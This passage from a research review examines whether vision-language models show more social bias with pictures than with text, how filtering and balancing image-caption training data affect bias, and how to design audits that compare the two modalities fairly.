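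A model that answers "unknown" less often isn't necessarily more biased, because it could pick the man and the woman equally often. But when the models did pick someone, they chose the stereotypical person about three quarters of the time. Suppose that share is the same for text and pictures, and a model answers "unknown" to 92% of the text questions and 64% of the picture questions. Out of 100 questions of each kind, it would give 6 stereotypical answers and 2 opposite ones from text, compared with 27 and 9 from pictures. It would give more stereotypical answers from pictures even though its preference for the stereotype was no stronger.

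The two versions also differ in wording. The text version tells the story and names both people in the answer options. The picture version drops the story, and its answer options are the person on the left or the person on the right. Given only a picture of two people and the question "Who was the secretary?", a model may answer as if one of them was, so some of the 29 points may come from the missing story.

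Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, kept more of the content the same between picture and text. They wrote 378 questions that ask for a judgement based only on appearance, such as whom to hire, and had Gemini rewrite each picture and question as one sentence. Most of the 16 models did worse with the picture, although a few, including InternVL3, did about as well or slightly better. A sentence that spells out someone's race or tattoos may also make it more obvious that the question is unfair.

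### GPT-4o as a judge of students

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-MMBias*, compared GPT-4o's responses to portraits of students with its responses to written descriptions. One test measured which groups the model associated with positive words or with education. In another, the model had to recommend one of two equally qualified students. Each test gives an index from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference. Severity is the index's distance from 0.5, so it can't exceed 0.5.

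| Trait | Association, text | Association, images | Decisions, text | Decisions, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
| Class | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| Health | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| Hobby | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

With images, the bias was statistically significant for race, class and health, but none of the text results were significant. If GPT-4o never refused, the severity of 0.187 for race with images would mean it recommended the student from one racial group 69% of the time, compared with 51% with text.

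Severity doesn't reflect the direction of the bias, so the table doesn't show which group benefited. In the main experiment, most of the ten models favoured healthier students but also poorer ones, so the bias did not always go against the disadvantaged group.

Li and colleagues describe images as a "backdoor" past safeguards that work on text. However, a difference in how often the model refuses could produce the same numbers. The model could refuse to recommend anyone, and the researchers scored each refusal as 0.5, which is neutral. Suppose GPT-4o favours one group in 70% of the choices it makes, whether it gets text or images. The severity is then 0.20 if it never refuses, but 0.01 if it refuses 95% of the time. Those two figures are close to the results for race, so we can't tell from the index alone whether images changed the model's preferences or only how often it refused.

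### How to count a refusal

Melange treats an answer such as "unsure" as the fair one, and Edu-MMBias treats it as neutral. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) treat it as missing data in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, because it gives them nothing to compare between groups. They tried questions from four earlier image benchmarks, most of which ask about the person in the picture. Depending on the benchmark, GPT-5 refused 49 to 97% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100%. Three open models refused 35 to 94%.

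InternVL3.5-38B refused 80% of the questions from SB-Bench, which pairs BBQ-style questions with real images, but its score in Melange implies that it answered "unknown" to only about 40% of the picture questions. Whether a model declines to judge someone in a picture therefore seems to depend heavily on the pictures and wording used.

To avoid refusals, Hirota and colleagues stopped asking about the person in the picture and asked for something unrelated: a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a term such as "linear algebra", or the answer to an exam question. They attached the photo as if it showed the user, with a note such as "I've attached my photo". A fair model may give the story's main character the user's gender, but the character's job should not depend on it.

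None of the five models checked for refusals refused these requests. All 20 models in the full test gave different answers depending on the user's apparent gender or race. GPT-4o, for example, wrote more stories about mechanics for men and more about nurses for women.

This method measures how a model treats its user, while Melange measures how it judges strangers, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Scores were largely unrelated even among the three tasks with user photos, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21.

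### A photo of the user, or "I'm a woman"

Hirota and colleagues also compared photos with words on the story task. The text model Qwen2.5-7B, which learned the user's gender from a line such as "Hi! I'm a woman", had a gender bias score of 21.43. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which saw a photo instead, scored 27.32. For two equally large groups of users, the score for a job or trait in the stories works out as

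score = 100 × |share of its appearances in women's stories − share in men's stories|

The researchers then average these scores. A score of 21.43 corresponds to a typical split of about 61 to 39 between women and men (or the reverse), and 27.32 to about 64 to 36. Any job that appears in only one story scores 100, so a model that writes more varied stories can also get a higher score, unless the researchers excluded rare jobs.

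The six-point difference is small compared with the range among image-text models, which scored from 14 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 48 (InternVL3.5-14B) on this task. It also comes from comparing two different models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had additional training on images, which could have changed its stories even for users who state their gender in words. Testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with "I'm a woman" would separate the effect of the photo from the effect of the training.

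### The same models with and without a picture

Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, tested the same models with pictures and with words alone. They asked six models for stories about a man and a woman in a given relationship, such as hackathon teammates. Each of the 1,440 prompts came with a generated picture of two people. They then repeated the test without the picture, and again with a blank image. They compared the male and female characters on eight measures, including warmth, social status and who was the main character.

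Their tables allow 48 comparisons between the full prompt and text alone, one for each model and measure. The bias had the same direction in 44 of them. It was larger with the picture in 26 of the 48 and with text alone in the other 22, so the picture didn't consistently increase the bias.

The blank image changed the results for social status:

| Model | With picture | Text alone | Blank image |
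|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −13.1 | −8.4 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −3.9 | −5.9 | +2.7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | −2.6 | −3.9 | +1.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | −1.5 | −10.0 | +19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +3.0 | +0.6 | +8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.9 | +3.8 | +2.0 |

(A positive score means that the man had higher status more often than the woman. The scores are in percentage points and leave out stories with no status difference.)

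The blank image reversed the direction of the bias in four of the models, so using blank images to measure how these models respond to text alone would give the wrong answer. Janus-Pro-7B also scored exactly zero on three other measures with the blank image, which suggests that it no longer wrote usable stories.

The status scores also depend on which language model judges the stories. GPT-4o's score with pictures was −13.1 with GLM-4-9B, the judge used in the table, and −25.3 with a Mistral model, a bigger difference than removing the picture made.

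The pictures had little effect here because the prompts already gave the characters' names and genders, and the researchers rejected pictures with obvious gender stereotypes. In Melange, by contrast, the picture was the model's only source of information about the two people.

### Written stories and drawn ones

Comparing written with drawn output usually means comparing different models. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, that describe two people but leave open which of them has a certain trait or role. In one, a truck driver and an optometrist are present at an event, and one of them fails to help. The researchers checked whether the output gave this role to the stereotypical person, the other person or neither. The table shows averages for four commercial image generators:

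| Format | Fits the stereotype | Neutral | Goes against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 62% | 12% |
| Storyboard | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| Four-panel comic | 44% | 18% | 38% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the study's results for each model and language.)

A photo shows one moment, so it can leave open who failed to help, while a comic has to show what happened. Comics fitted the stereotype more often than photos, but also went against it more often. Among the pictures that gave the role to one of the two people, about 69% of photos fitted the stereotype, compared with 58% of storyboards and 54% of comics.

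The text models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote stereotyped stories about as often as the image generators made stereotyped photos, but their share of neutral stories was closer to that of the storyboards. If both matches are close, roughly a third of the written stories went against the stereotype, more than fitted it. So text and photos look about equally biased if we count only stereotyped outputs, but text looks less biased if we subtract the outputs that go against the stereotype.

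A model can make neutral pictures without being fair. The open generators FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL made neutral pictures 94% of the time, largely because they didn't follow the prompts well.

### Four possible explanations

Researchers have suggested several reasons why the same model might respond differently to a picture and a description. Each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
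|---|---|
| Developers do most fairness training with text | The gap appears during that training and shrinks if developers add examples with pictures |
| Pictures imply a trait, while text states it | Text that only implies the trait, for example through a name, produces as much bias as a picture |
| Models learn extra associations from image-text pairs | The gap is largest for the associations that are most skewed in those pairs |
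| Language habits override the picture | The bias is about the same with and without the picture |

**Fairness training** would explain why the gap in Melange depends on the model family, since models in a family usually have similar training. But they also tend to share image-text data, so the third explanation fits equally well. The high refusal rates for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which safeguards work only on text. The most direct check would be to test a model before and after fairness training, but none of these comparisons does that.

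Hirota and colleagues report that when a prompt states a persona in text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often adds a disclaimer, for example that it would describe a cardinal "the same way anyone would". It did not add these disclaimers when a photo showed the persona, which suggests that the model is more careful when a prompt mentions the trait openly.

Text can also imply a trait. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Over 300,000 responses, the choices depended most on the gender a name suggested, then on age, popularity and race. So implied traits can produce bias without a picture, but a full test would also compare names with openly stated traits. Xu and Wang found no consistent gap when their prompts stated gender both with and without a picture, which also fits this explanation.

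Much of the gender bias in CLIP can be predicted from its captioned training pictures, so an image encoder could bring similar associations into a chat model. This could explain the higher score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the difference between implied and stated gender could explain it equally well. To test the training-data explanation, researchers would need to compare the gap for each association with the model's training data.

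Fang and colleagues gave five models pictures with incomplete captions. In one example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. A model may still answer "volleyball" because the word fits the sentence so well. Even in cases where a model had correctly answered separate questions about who was doing what, its accuracy on the caption was 2 to 8 percentage points lower when the text alone very strongly favoured the wrong word.

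This experiment was not about social bias. Fang and colleagues also write that such errors are harder to find in stronger models. If the same thing happens with stereotypes, it could explain why Xu and Wang found similar biases with and without pictures, but not why a model becomes more biased when shown a picture.

### What a portrait adds to a description

A portrait of a Black student shows details that the phrase "a Black student" leaves out, such as clothes and expression. The chat model can respond to any of these, so a difference between its responses to the text and the picture isn't always due to the trait the researchers meant to test.

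Generated portraits make this harder to rule out, because the generator itself produces stereotypes. Li and colleagues prompted DALL-E 3 to suggest class through clothing and background, and health through subtle visual cues. They rejected about 11% of the pictures, and about one in seven of those rejections was because of stereotypes. But a pattern can exist across many portraits without being visible in any one of them.

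For example, suppose the generator draws glasses on 40% of the white students and 20% of the Black students, and the chat model picks students with glasses more often. The results would show a racial bias with pictures and none with text, even if race itself had no effect on the model's choices. Melange has a similar weakness. Rezaei and colleagues matched the two people in each picture on age, gender and race, except for the trait under test, but the two may still differ in clothing or expression.

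In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by changing only the face in real photographs. Their 480 images cover six occupations and ten demographic groups. The five models they tested still treated the groups differently, by amounts that varied a lot with the task. Clothes and background therefore can't account for all the bias that models show with pictures. Researchers would need to compare photographs like these with matching descriptions to find out how much clothes and background contribute to the gap between pictures and text.

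### How general the difference is

The best-supported claim is that many chat models are more willing to judge strangers on thin evidence when shown a picture of them than when given a description in words. The evidence comes mainly from Melange, where all 23 models changed in this direction. Most models in CSR-Bench did too. The size of the effect is much less certain, because Melange also changed the wording and used generated pictures. GPT-4o's results for race are more dramatic, but they come from one model and may partly reflect refusals.

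That doesn't show that models are generally more biased with pictures. In the only story-writing test that used the same models throughout, adding a picture increased gender bias about as often as it reduced it. That test covered only gender, which was also one of the traits with no significant bias in the GPT-4o study. Pictures could still make a larger difference to stories involving race or class.

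## Whether filtering images and text separately can work

To reduce bias in training data, a developer could filter or rebalance the images and captions separately. This works for content that is harmful on its own and for groups that rarely appear. It is a poor way to weaken the link between a word and a group of people, because that link depends on which captions go with which images.

### What separate rules are good for

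Some pictures are illegal whatever their captions say, so a filter can catch them without using the captions. *Who's in and who's out?* recounts that a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, partly by matching digital fingerprints of images, and that the dataset went offline in December 2023. A text filter can also catch slurs even when the picture looks harmless.

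Separate rules for images and text can also correct severe underrepresentation. If only 2% of the people in a dataset look older than 70, the developer can collect more pictures of older people without studying the captions first. These rules take little work to set up because image classifiers and word lists already exist and nobody has to label image-text pairs.

### Balanced pictures and captions can still be linked

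Take 1,000 invented image-text pairs. Each picture shows one person, and each caption contains either "doctor" or "nurse".

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| "Nurse" | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Separate audits would show as many women as men in the pictures and each word equally often in the captions, even though 80% of the doctors are men. Gender associations in captioned pictures predict much of the gender bias in CLIP models, so a model trained on these image-caption pairs would probably link doctors with men.

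The odds ratio is one way to measure the link:

(male doctors × female nurses) / (female doctors × male nurses) = (400 × 400) / (100 × 100) = 16

If gender and occupation were not linked, the odds ratio would be 1. Suppose an image rule deletes half of the men at random, leaving 200 male doctors and 50 male nurses. The odds ratio is still (200 × 400) / (100 × 50) = 16, because the rule halves one number in the numerator and one in the denominator. A text rule that deletes half of the "nurse" captions at random also leaves the ratio at 16.

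Deleting men raises women's share of the doctors from 20% to 33%, but it also raises their share of the nurses from 80% to 89%.

In practice, a rule for filtering images can use more than gender. A rule that deletes images of men in white coats would probably remove more male doctors than male nurses, and so weaken the link between gender and job without using the captions. This only helps when the role is visible, and a photograph rarely shows who is the boss.

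### Deleting pairs or weighting them

To break the link reliably, the developer has to consider each picture together with its caption. For example, the developer could delete 300 of the male-doctor pairs and 300 of the female-nurse pairs. That leaves 100 pairs of each kind, or 400 of the original 1,000.

The other option is to keep every pair but change how much each one counts in training. If each male doctor or female nurse has a weight of 0.625, and each female doctor or male nurse has a weight of 2.5, each of the four groups counts as 250 pairs.

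Weighting has a cost as well, because 200 of the pairs now carry half of the total weight, and any peculiarities in them matter more. A standard formula for the effective sample size gives

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640

The weighted data is therefore about as informative as 640 equally weighted pairs, which is more than the 400 left after deletion but well short of 1,000.

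Both methods get much harder with several traits at once. Two genders, seven racial groups and three age bands make 42 groups for every word. If the smallest group has two of 1,000 pictures of doctors, deleting pictures until all the groups are the same size leaves 84 image-text pairs. Weighting the groups equally would instead count each of those two pictures about 12 times. The model might then learn what two particular people look like, and a single labelling error would affect half of the group's pictures.

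Balancing thousands of concepts is also difficult because one caption can contain several of them. Suppose a photo of a female doctor has the caption "Doctor at the hospital reception desk". Giving the photo a higher weight helps to balance "doctor", but it also strengthens the association of "hospital" and "reception" with women. The developer has to accept an approximate balance or decide which words matter most.

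### What text rules have removed

The best-known audit of a text-filtering rule concerns C4, a collection of web text that Google built from an April 2019 crawl and used to train the language model T5. Google dropped every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, such as "sex". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated C4 with and without its blocklist filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were in groups with largely sexual content. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

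Dodge and colleagues also used a program trained on tweets to estimate which variety of English each document was in:

| Variety of English | Documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The program may be less accurate on web pages than on tweets, but the gap is very large. The list isn't the main reason C4 contains so little African American English, though. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished collection, and restoring the deleted documents would raise its share only to about 0.11%.

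Among identity terms, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out. The researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list mostly removed what it was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. Some image generators use T5 to encode their prompts, so this text filter can affect images too.

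Filtering image-text pairs by their captions also removes images. Many developers, for example, keep only pairs with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of removing the other images. They trained versions of SigLIP, a CLIP-style model, either on English pairs alone or on pairs from the whole web with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs.

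| Test | English pairs only | Worldwide pairs, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (common objects, mostly Western photos) | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |

The English-only models sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, mistaking Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower, for example. A developer who looked only at ImageNet, one of the most widely used tests, would conclude that the English rule had improved the model.

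The household photographs are labelled with each family's income, so this is one of the few studies with evidence on class. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of the items in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. For the model trained on worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. The language rule therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the gap.

Pouget and colleagues point out that recognising a poor family's stove differs from avoiding stereotypes about poor people, which they didn't test. They partly avoided the trade-off by training on worldwide data first and then briefly on English pairs, which raised landmark accuracy to over 45.5% without any loss on ImageNet. The reverse order worked less well.

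### How an image filter changed the words

OpenAI saw the opposite effect with DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. To keep violent and sexual pictures out of the training data, it trained classifiers that used only the image. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company tested these filters by training two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

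For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the image filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

OpenAI suggests two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same explanations for the later model. The filters were also deliberately strict, and removed about 5% of the dataset although most of those pictures broke no rule.

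The average drop in the frequency of "woman" is too small to explain the change in generated pictures of chief executives. If 20% of the original pictures of chief executives showed women, and the filters removed 14% of those pictures and 6% of the ones showing men, women's share would fall only to 18.6%. Either the filters removed a much larger share of female executives than of women in general, or the generator exaggerated a small change. Counting women across the whole dataset would not have revealed either problem.

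To repair the damage, OpenAI weighted the pictures that were left. It trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and turned the answer into a weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Pictures of this type are four times as likely to occur in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each remaining one counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of finding broad types of picture that had become too rare.

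After weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. The weights came from the images alone, but they also corrected the word frequencies because weighting an image also weights its caption. However, the method only restores the balance of the original data. In the doctor and nurse example, it would restore the original imbalance of 400 male doctors to 100 female ones.

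### Filters that compare pictures with captions

The CLIP matching step that LAION and DataComp use considers both the image and the text in a pair, so it can change the link between a word and a group, including by making it stronger.

Suppose the filter keeps 40% of the male doctors and female nurses in the example, but only 30% of the female doctors and male nurses, because CLIP gives the more typical combinations higher scores. That leaves 160 male doctors and 30 female ones. Women's share of the doctors falls from 20% to 16%, and the odds ratio rises from 16 to 28, although women and men are still equally common overall.

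*Who's in and who's out?* used DataComp's rule to keep the best-scoring 30% of 12.8 million pairs. To see whom this affected, the researchers used Amazon's image recognition software to label the gender of the person in about 11,000 pictures that each showed a single face. Before filtering there were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women, and afterwards 63.9% more, so women's share fell from 41% to 38%. Measuring with CLIP's own embeddings instead gave a slightly smaller drop, from 44% to 42%.

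The effect depended on age. Among children and teenagers, pictures of girls were more common and passed the filter more often, while above the age of 20 this was true of pictures of men. The filter therefore tended to remove older women and younger men, who were already less common, and this would strengthen the link between women and youth.

The captions showed similar patterns. Captions that combined "girl" or "queen" with a word for women passed more often than those that combined them with a word for men. The reverse was true for "technology", "career" and "person". Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" had especially low pass rates.

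The researchers conclude that the filter tends to exclude groups that are already under-represented, but their results for race don't fit this well. Pictures that CLIP's embeddings placed near Black faces passed most often, followed by those placed near Latino, white and Asian faces, although white faces were by far the most common.

Pass rates also can't show that CLIP rejected a picture because of who was in it. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next type of website, and English captions passed 48% of the time. Websites differ in how many women appear in their pictures, so a filter that favours stock photos can change the gender balance without responding to gender.

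The study also gives a reason to keep separate rules for explicit material. DataComp had already applied a text filter for sexual content, but the researchers still found 211 explicit captions among about 4,100 from adult and similar websites. The matching step removed all but 11 of these, though it isn't designed to. The researchers estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 explicit captions would remain in the full dataset.

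Ghate and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models that result from such choices and found that the training dataset predicted bias better than the model's design did. Datasets that a neural network had selected for performance were associated with bias scores 0.608 higher than those for the baseline datasets, on a scale where 0.8 usually counts as a large effect.

However, the scores measure how strongly a model links one group with pleasant things and another with unpleasant ones, and eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. A better model might well learn more firmly that flowers are pleasant, so part of the 0.608 may reflect ordinary learning rather than prejudice.

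### Balancing the pairs

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, ran the largest test of balancing, with more than 150 CLIP-style models. Their score for representation bias is the gap between a group's share and a chosen target. For association bias, they use a simple difference:

association bias = |P(label | group) − P(label | not in group)|

The doctor and nurse pairs have a representation bias of 0 when the target is 50%. Their association bias is 0.6, because "doctor" appears with 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

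The M4 method detects perceived gender and occupation separately in the picture and in the caption. It then removes the correlation between gender and occupation for every combination, including gender in the picture with occupation in the caption. Choosing exactly which picture-caption pairs to keep is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. M4 therefore gives each pair a probability of staying in the dataset and samples accordingly.

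This removed only about 10% of the data, compared with 60% for equal deletion in the example, probably because most pictures on the web don't show a person with an identifiable occupation.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried balancing gender against related words such as "computer" and "briefcase". They wanted to remove indirect links, such as one between pilots and men through cockpits and machines. This reduced representation bias further, but association bias was worse than when they balanced only occupations. The extra requirements probably conflicted with the original ones.

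Representation bias also depended mostly on the last data the model saw, even if that was only 10% of the training. Association bias changed gradually with the amount of balanced data, whether it came first or last. A developer can therefore fix a model's general lean towards men with a short final round of training on balanced data, but has to balance the data from the beginning to weaken the model's link between men and engineering.

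In the most realistic test, the researchers trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, one with balancing and one without. They showed each model a random picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job. The scores below are for the most biased occupation. A score of 38.8 means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time.

| Test | Without balancing | With balancing |
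|---|---|---|
| Association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias, MIAP (people in scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Finding the right caption, COCO | 86.0% | 87.1% |

Bias fell by 12 to 28%, with no loss of accuracy. In earlier tests with less carefully selected data, balancing had made models better at recognizing objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. The researchers traced the decline in matching to the loss of pictures containing people, which are common in the caption tests and rare in ImageNet.

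Most of the bias remained, even though the method had removed the measured link between gender and occupation from the data as far as it could. The labels may have missed many workers, and the model could still learn from indirect links. This version also included the extra words that had made association bias worse in the smaller tests, so balancing only the occupations might have worked better. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues themselves call data balancing insufficient for fair behaviour.

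Later training can also undo some of the benefit. According to *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), earlier research found that reducing bias before fine-tuning does little to prevent discriminatory results, because the fine-tuning data can introduce its own associations.

### Choosing which duplicates to keep

Developers remove near-duplicates to save money, but this can unintentionally change which people appear in the data. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called SemDeDup on LAION-400M. SemDeDup sorts the pictures into 50,000 clusters of similar images. Within each cluster, it keeps one picture from every set of near-duplicates, which halves the dataset.

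Their version, FairDeDup, changes only which picture to keep. It tracks 110 descriptions of people, covering combinations of gender, age, skin tone, race and ethnicity. From each set of near-duplicates in a cluster, it keeps the picture closest to the description least represented so far in that cluster.

The researchers trained a CLIP model on each version and tested how well it recognised people's occupations and similar roles. The table shows the gap between groups in percentage points, averaged over the roles:

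| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

Ordinary deduplication (SemDeDup) made the gender and skin-tone gaps slightly larger, and FairDeDup undid roughly half of the increase. The difference was clearer for the role with the largest gender gap, which was 30.3 points with the full data, 34.6 with SemDeDup and 29.8 with FairDeDup. But FairDeDup widened the gap between middle-aged and younger people. All three models had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet.

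FairDeDup uses only the pictures, but it avoids part of the problem in the doctor and nurse example. It balances each cluster of pictures separately, so extra female nurses can't make up for missing female doctors. The cluster takes the place of the word "doctor". This fails if male and female dancers end up in different clusters, because neither cluster then has both men and women to balance. It also requires the role to be visible in the picture.

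### Newer datasets and rewritten captions

At least one major developer has since adopted balancing. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) applied the filtering from *CLIP the Bias* to a dataset of 10 billion images with captions in 109 languages. It took 90% of the image-caption pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages, a compromise between English-only and worldwide data.

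SigLIP 2 is the image encoder in Qwen3-VL, so a widely used chat model now has a component trained on partly balanced data. Tschannen and colleagues report that SigLIP 2 is fairer than the first SigLIP. But they also changed the training tasks and the mix of languages, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of balancing.

Other developers have focused on the captions. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models trained on machine-written captions did much better than those trained on the original alt text. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), however, machine-written captions made it easier to find the right video but harder to classify videos, perhaps because the wording was repetitive. The developers then had a small text model rewrite each caption "vividly" in fewer than thirty words.

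These results concern general performance and don't show how rewriting affects social bias. Rewriting could help because alt text often names a product and ignores the person, while a new caption can describe everyone in the picture. Girrbach and colleagues had models describe each person in LAION-400M separately, in plain and objective language. That would make it clear which of two people is the police officer and which is the suspect. But all the models they compared made some things up, especially when pictures were crowded or of low quality.

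Rewriting changes only the text, so 80% of the doctors in the example would still be men. It could even strengthen the link. Suppose the captioning model looks at the 100 female doctors and calls 30 of them nurses, then calls 30 of the 100 male nurses doctors:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" in the new caption | 430 | 70 | 500 |
| "Nurse" in the new caption | 70 | 430 | 500 |

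Women's share of the doctors falls from 20% to 14%. The pictures and the frequency of each word stay the same, so separate audits of pictures and captions would find no change. A second model that rewrites captions without access to the picture could add more errors, for example by turning "a nurse" into "a nurse at her desk".

A cautious captioning model might instead write "a woman in a white coat" without naming a job. This would weaken the link between gender and "doctor", but it would also leave fewer examples from which to learn the word.

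### Correcting the output

A developer can also leave the training data alone and change what the model produces. In 2022 OpenAI did this in DALL·E 2 for prompts that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. A twelvefold rise could be from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, so we can't tell from the ratio alone how diverse the images became.

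Correction of this kind can go wrong when the prompt implies a particular group. Google's Gemini drew racially diverse people when asked for German soldiers in 1943. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* to argue that the target mix of groups should depend on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a chief executive, the target could be equal shares or the shares in labour statistics. But a model asked for a player at the 2022 men's World Cup shouldn't be penalised for drawing only men.

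Their measure compares the generated pictures with a reference set that the developer chooses:

MPR = largest value of |average of c in generated pictures − average of c in reference set|

Here *c* is any question from a chosen list of yes-or-no questions about the person, such as "Is this a woman?". If women appear in 30% of the generated pictures and 50% of the reference set, the gap for that question is 0.2. The measure is the largest gap for any question on the list.

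The list matters because output, like training data, can be balanced on each attribute while the attributes are still linked. Suppose a model draws 50 white women and 50 Black men, and the reference set has equal numbers of white women, white men, Black women and Black men. The gap is 0 for "Is this a woman?" and for "Is this person Black?", but 0.5 for "Is this a white woman or a Black man?"

In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault similarly criticizes filters that block material flagged as biased, calling them "a simplistic approach" that can miss combined biases such as those against older women. For example, a set of pictures could have equal numbers of women and men, and of older and younger people, while nearly all the older people are men.

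Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible. Jung and colleagues note that 27 attributes can produce over 7 billion combined groups. They suggest using simpler lists, such as the 351 possible pairs of attributes. They also fine-tuned an image generator to reduce the measure, and report that it produced more balanced pictures than earlier methods did, at similar image quality.

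Even a good count of the people in images can miss which roles men and women are shown in. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues asked Google's image generator Imagen for a manager talking to a secretary, it drew the managers as men and the secretaries as women. Each picture had one man and one woman, so a correction based only on the number of men and women would not change them.

Correcting one model's outputs also has no effect on other models trained on the same data. A photo search based on CLIP doesn't generate images, so its results for "doctor" would be just as skewed after a developer corrected the pictures an image generator produces.

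## How to design an audit that compares images and text

Suppose an employer uses a chat model to screen job applications and wants to know whether including photos makes the model less fair. Most existing comparisons of images and text can't show this, because they changed something besides the modality, such as the wording or the model. A *cross-modal audit* tests for the same bias with image and text inputs so that the results can be compared.

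### What has to stay the same

The image and text halves of the audit need the same concepts, groups, task and reference point, and preferably the same model. If the text half covers engineers and the image half covers nurses, a difference in measured bias could come from the jobs rather than from the use of images or text.

The text and photo halves of an audit should ask for the same form of answer. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compares numeric scores with yes-or-no shortlisting decisions in hiring. The effects of different required qualifications differed in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model with scores, but in only 15 with yes-or-no decisions. An employer who asked for scores in the text half and decisions in the photo half might therefore find less bias with photos only because decisions are a coarser measure.

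Every CV also has to appear with every group. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of decisions by language models, job applications with Black names had an average rating of 2.96, and those with White names averaged 3.39. The gap arose because the two sets of names appeared on different mixes of applications. In the main part, which paired applications and names evenly, both averages were 3.18.

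The natural reference point for a hiring audit is equal treatment, where candidates with identical CVs have the same chance of an interview. Labour statistics are more useful as a reference point when an audit counts the people in pictures.

The image and text halves of the audit need to use the same version of the same model, so that differences in training can't explain differences in the results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. If the provider updates the model between the two halves, a change caused by the update could look like an effect of the photos.

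### Auditing the data or the model

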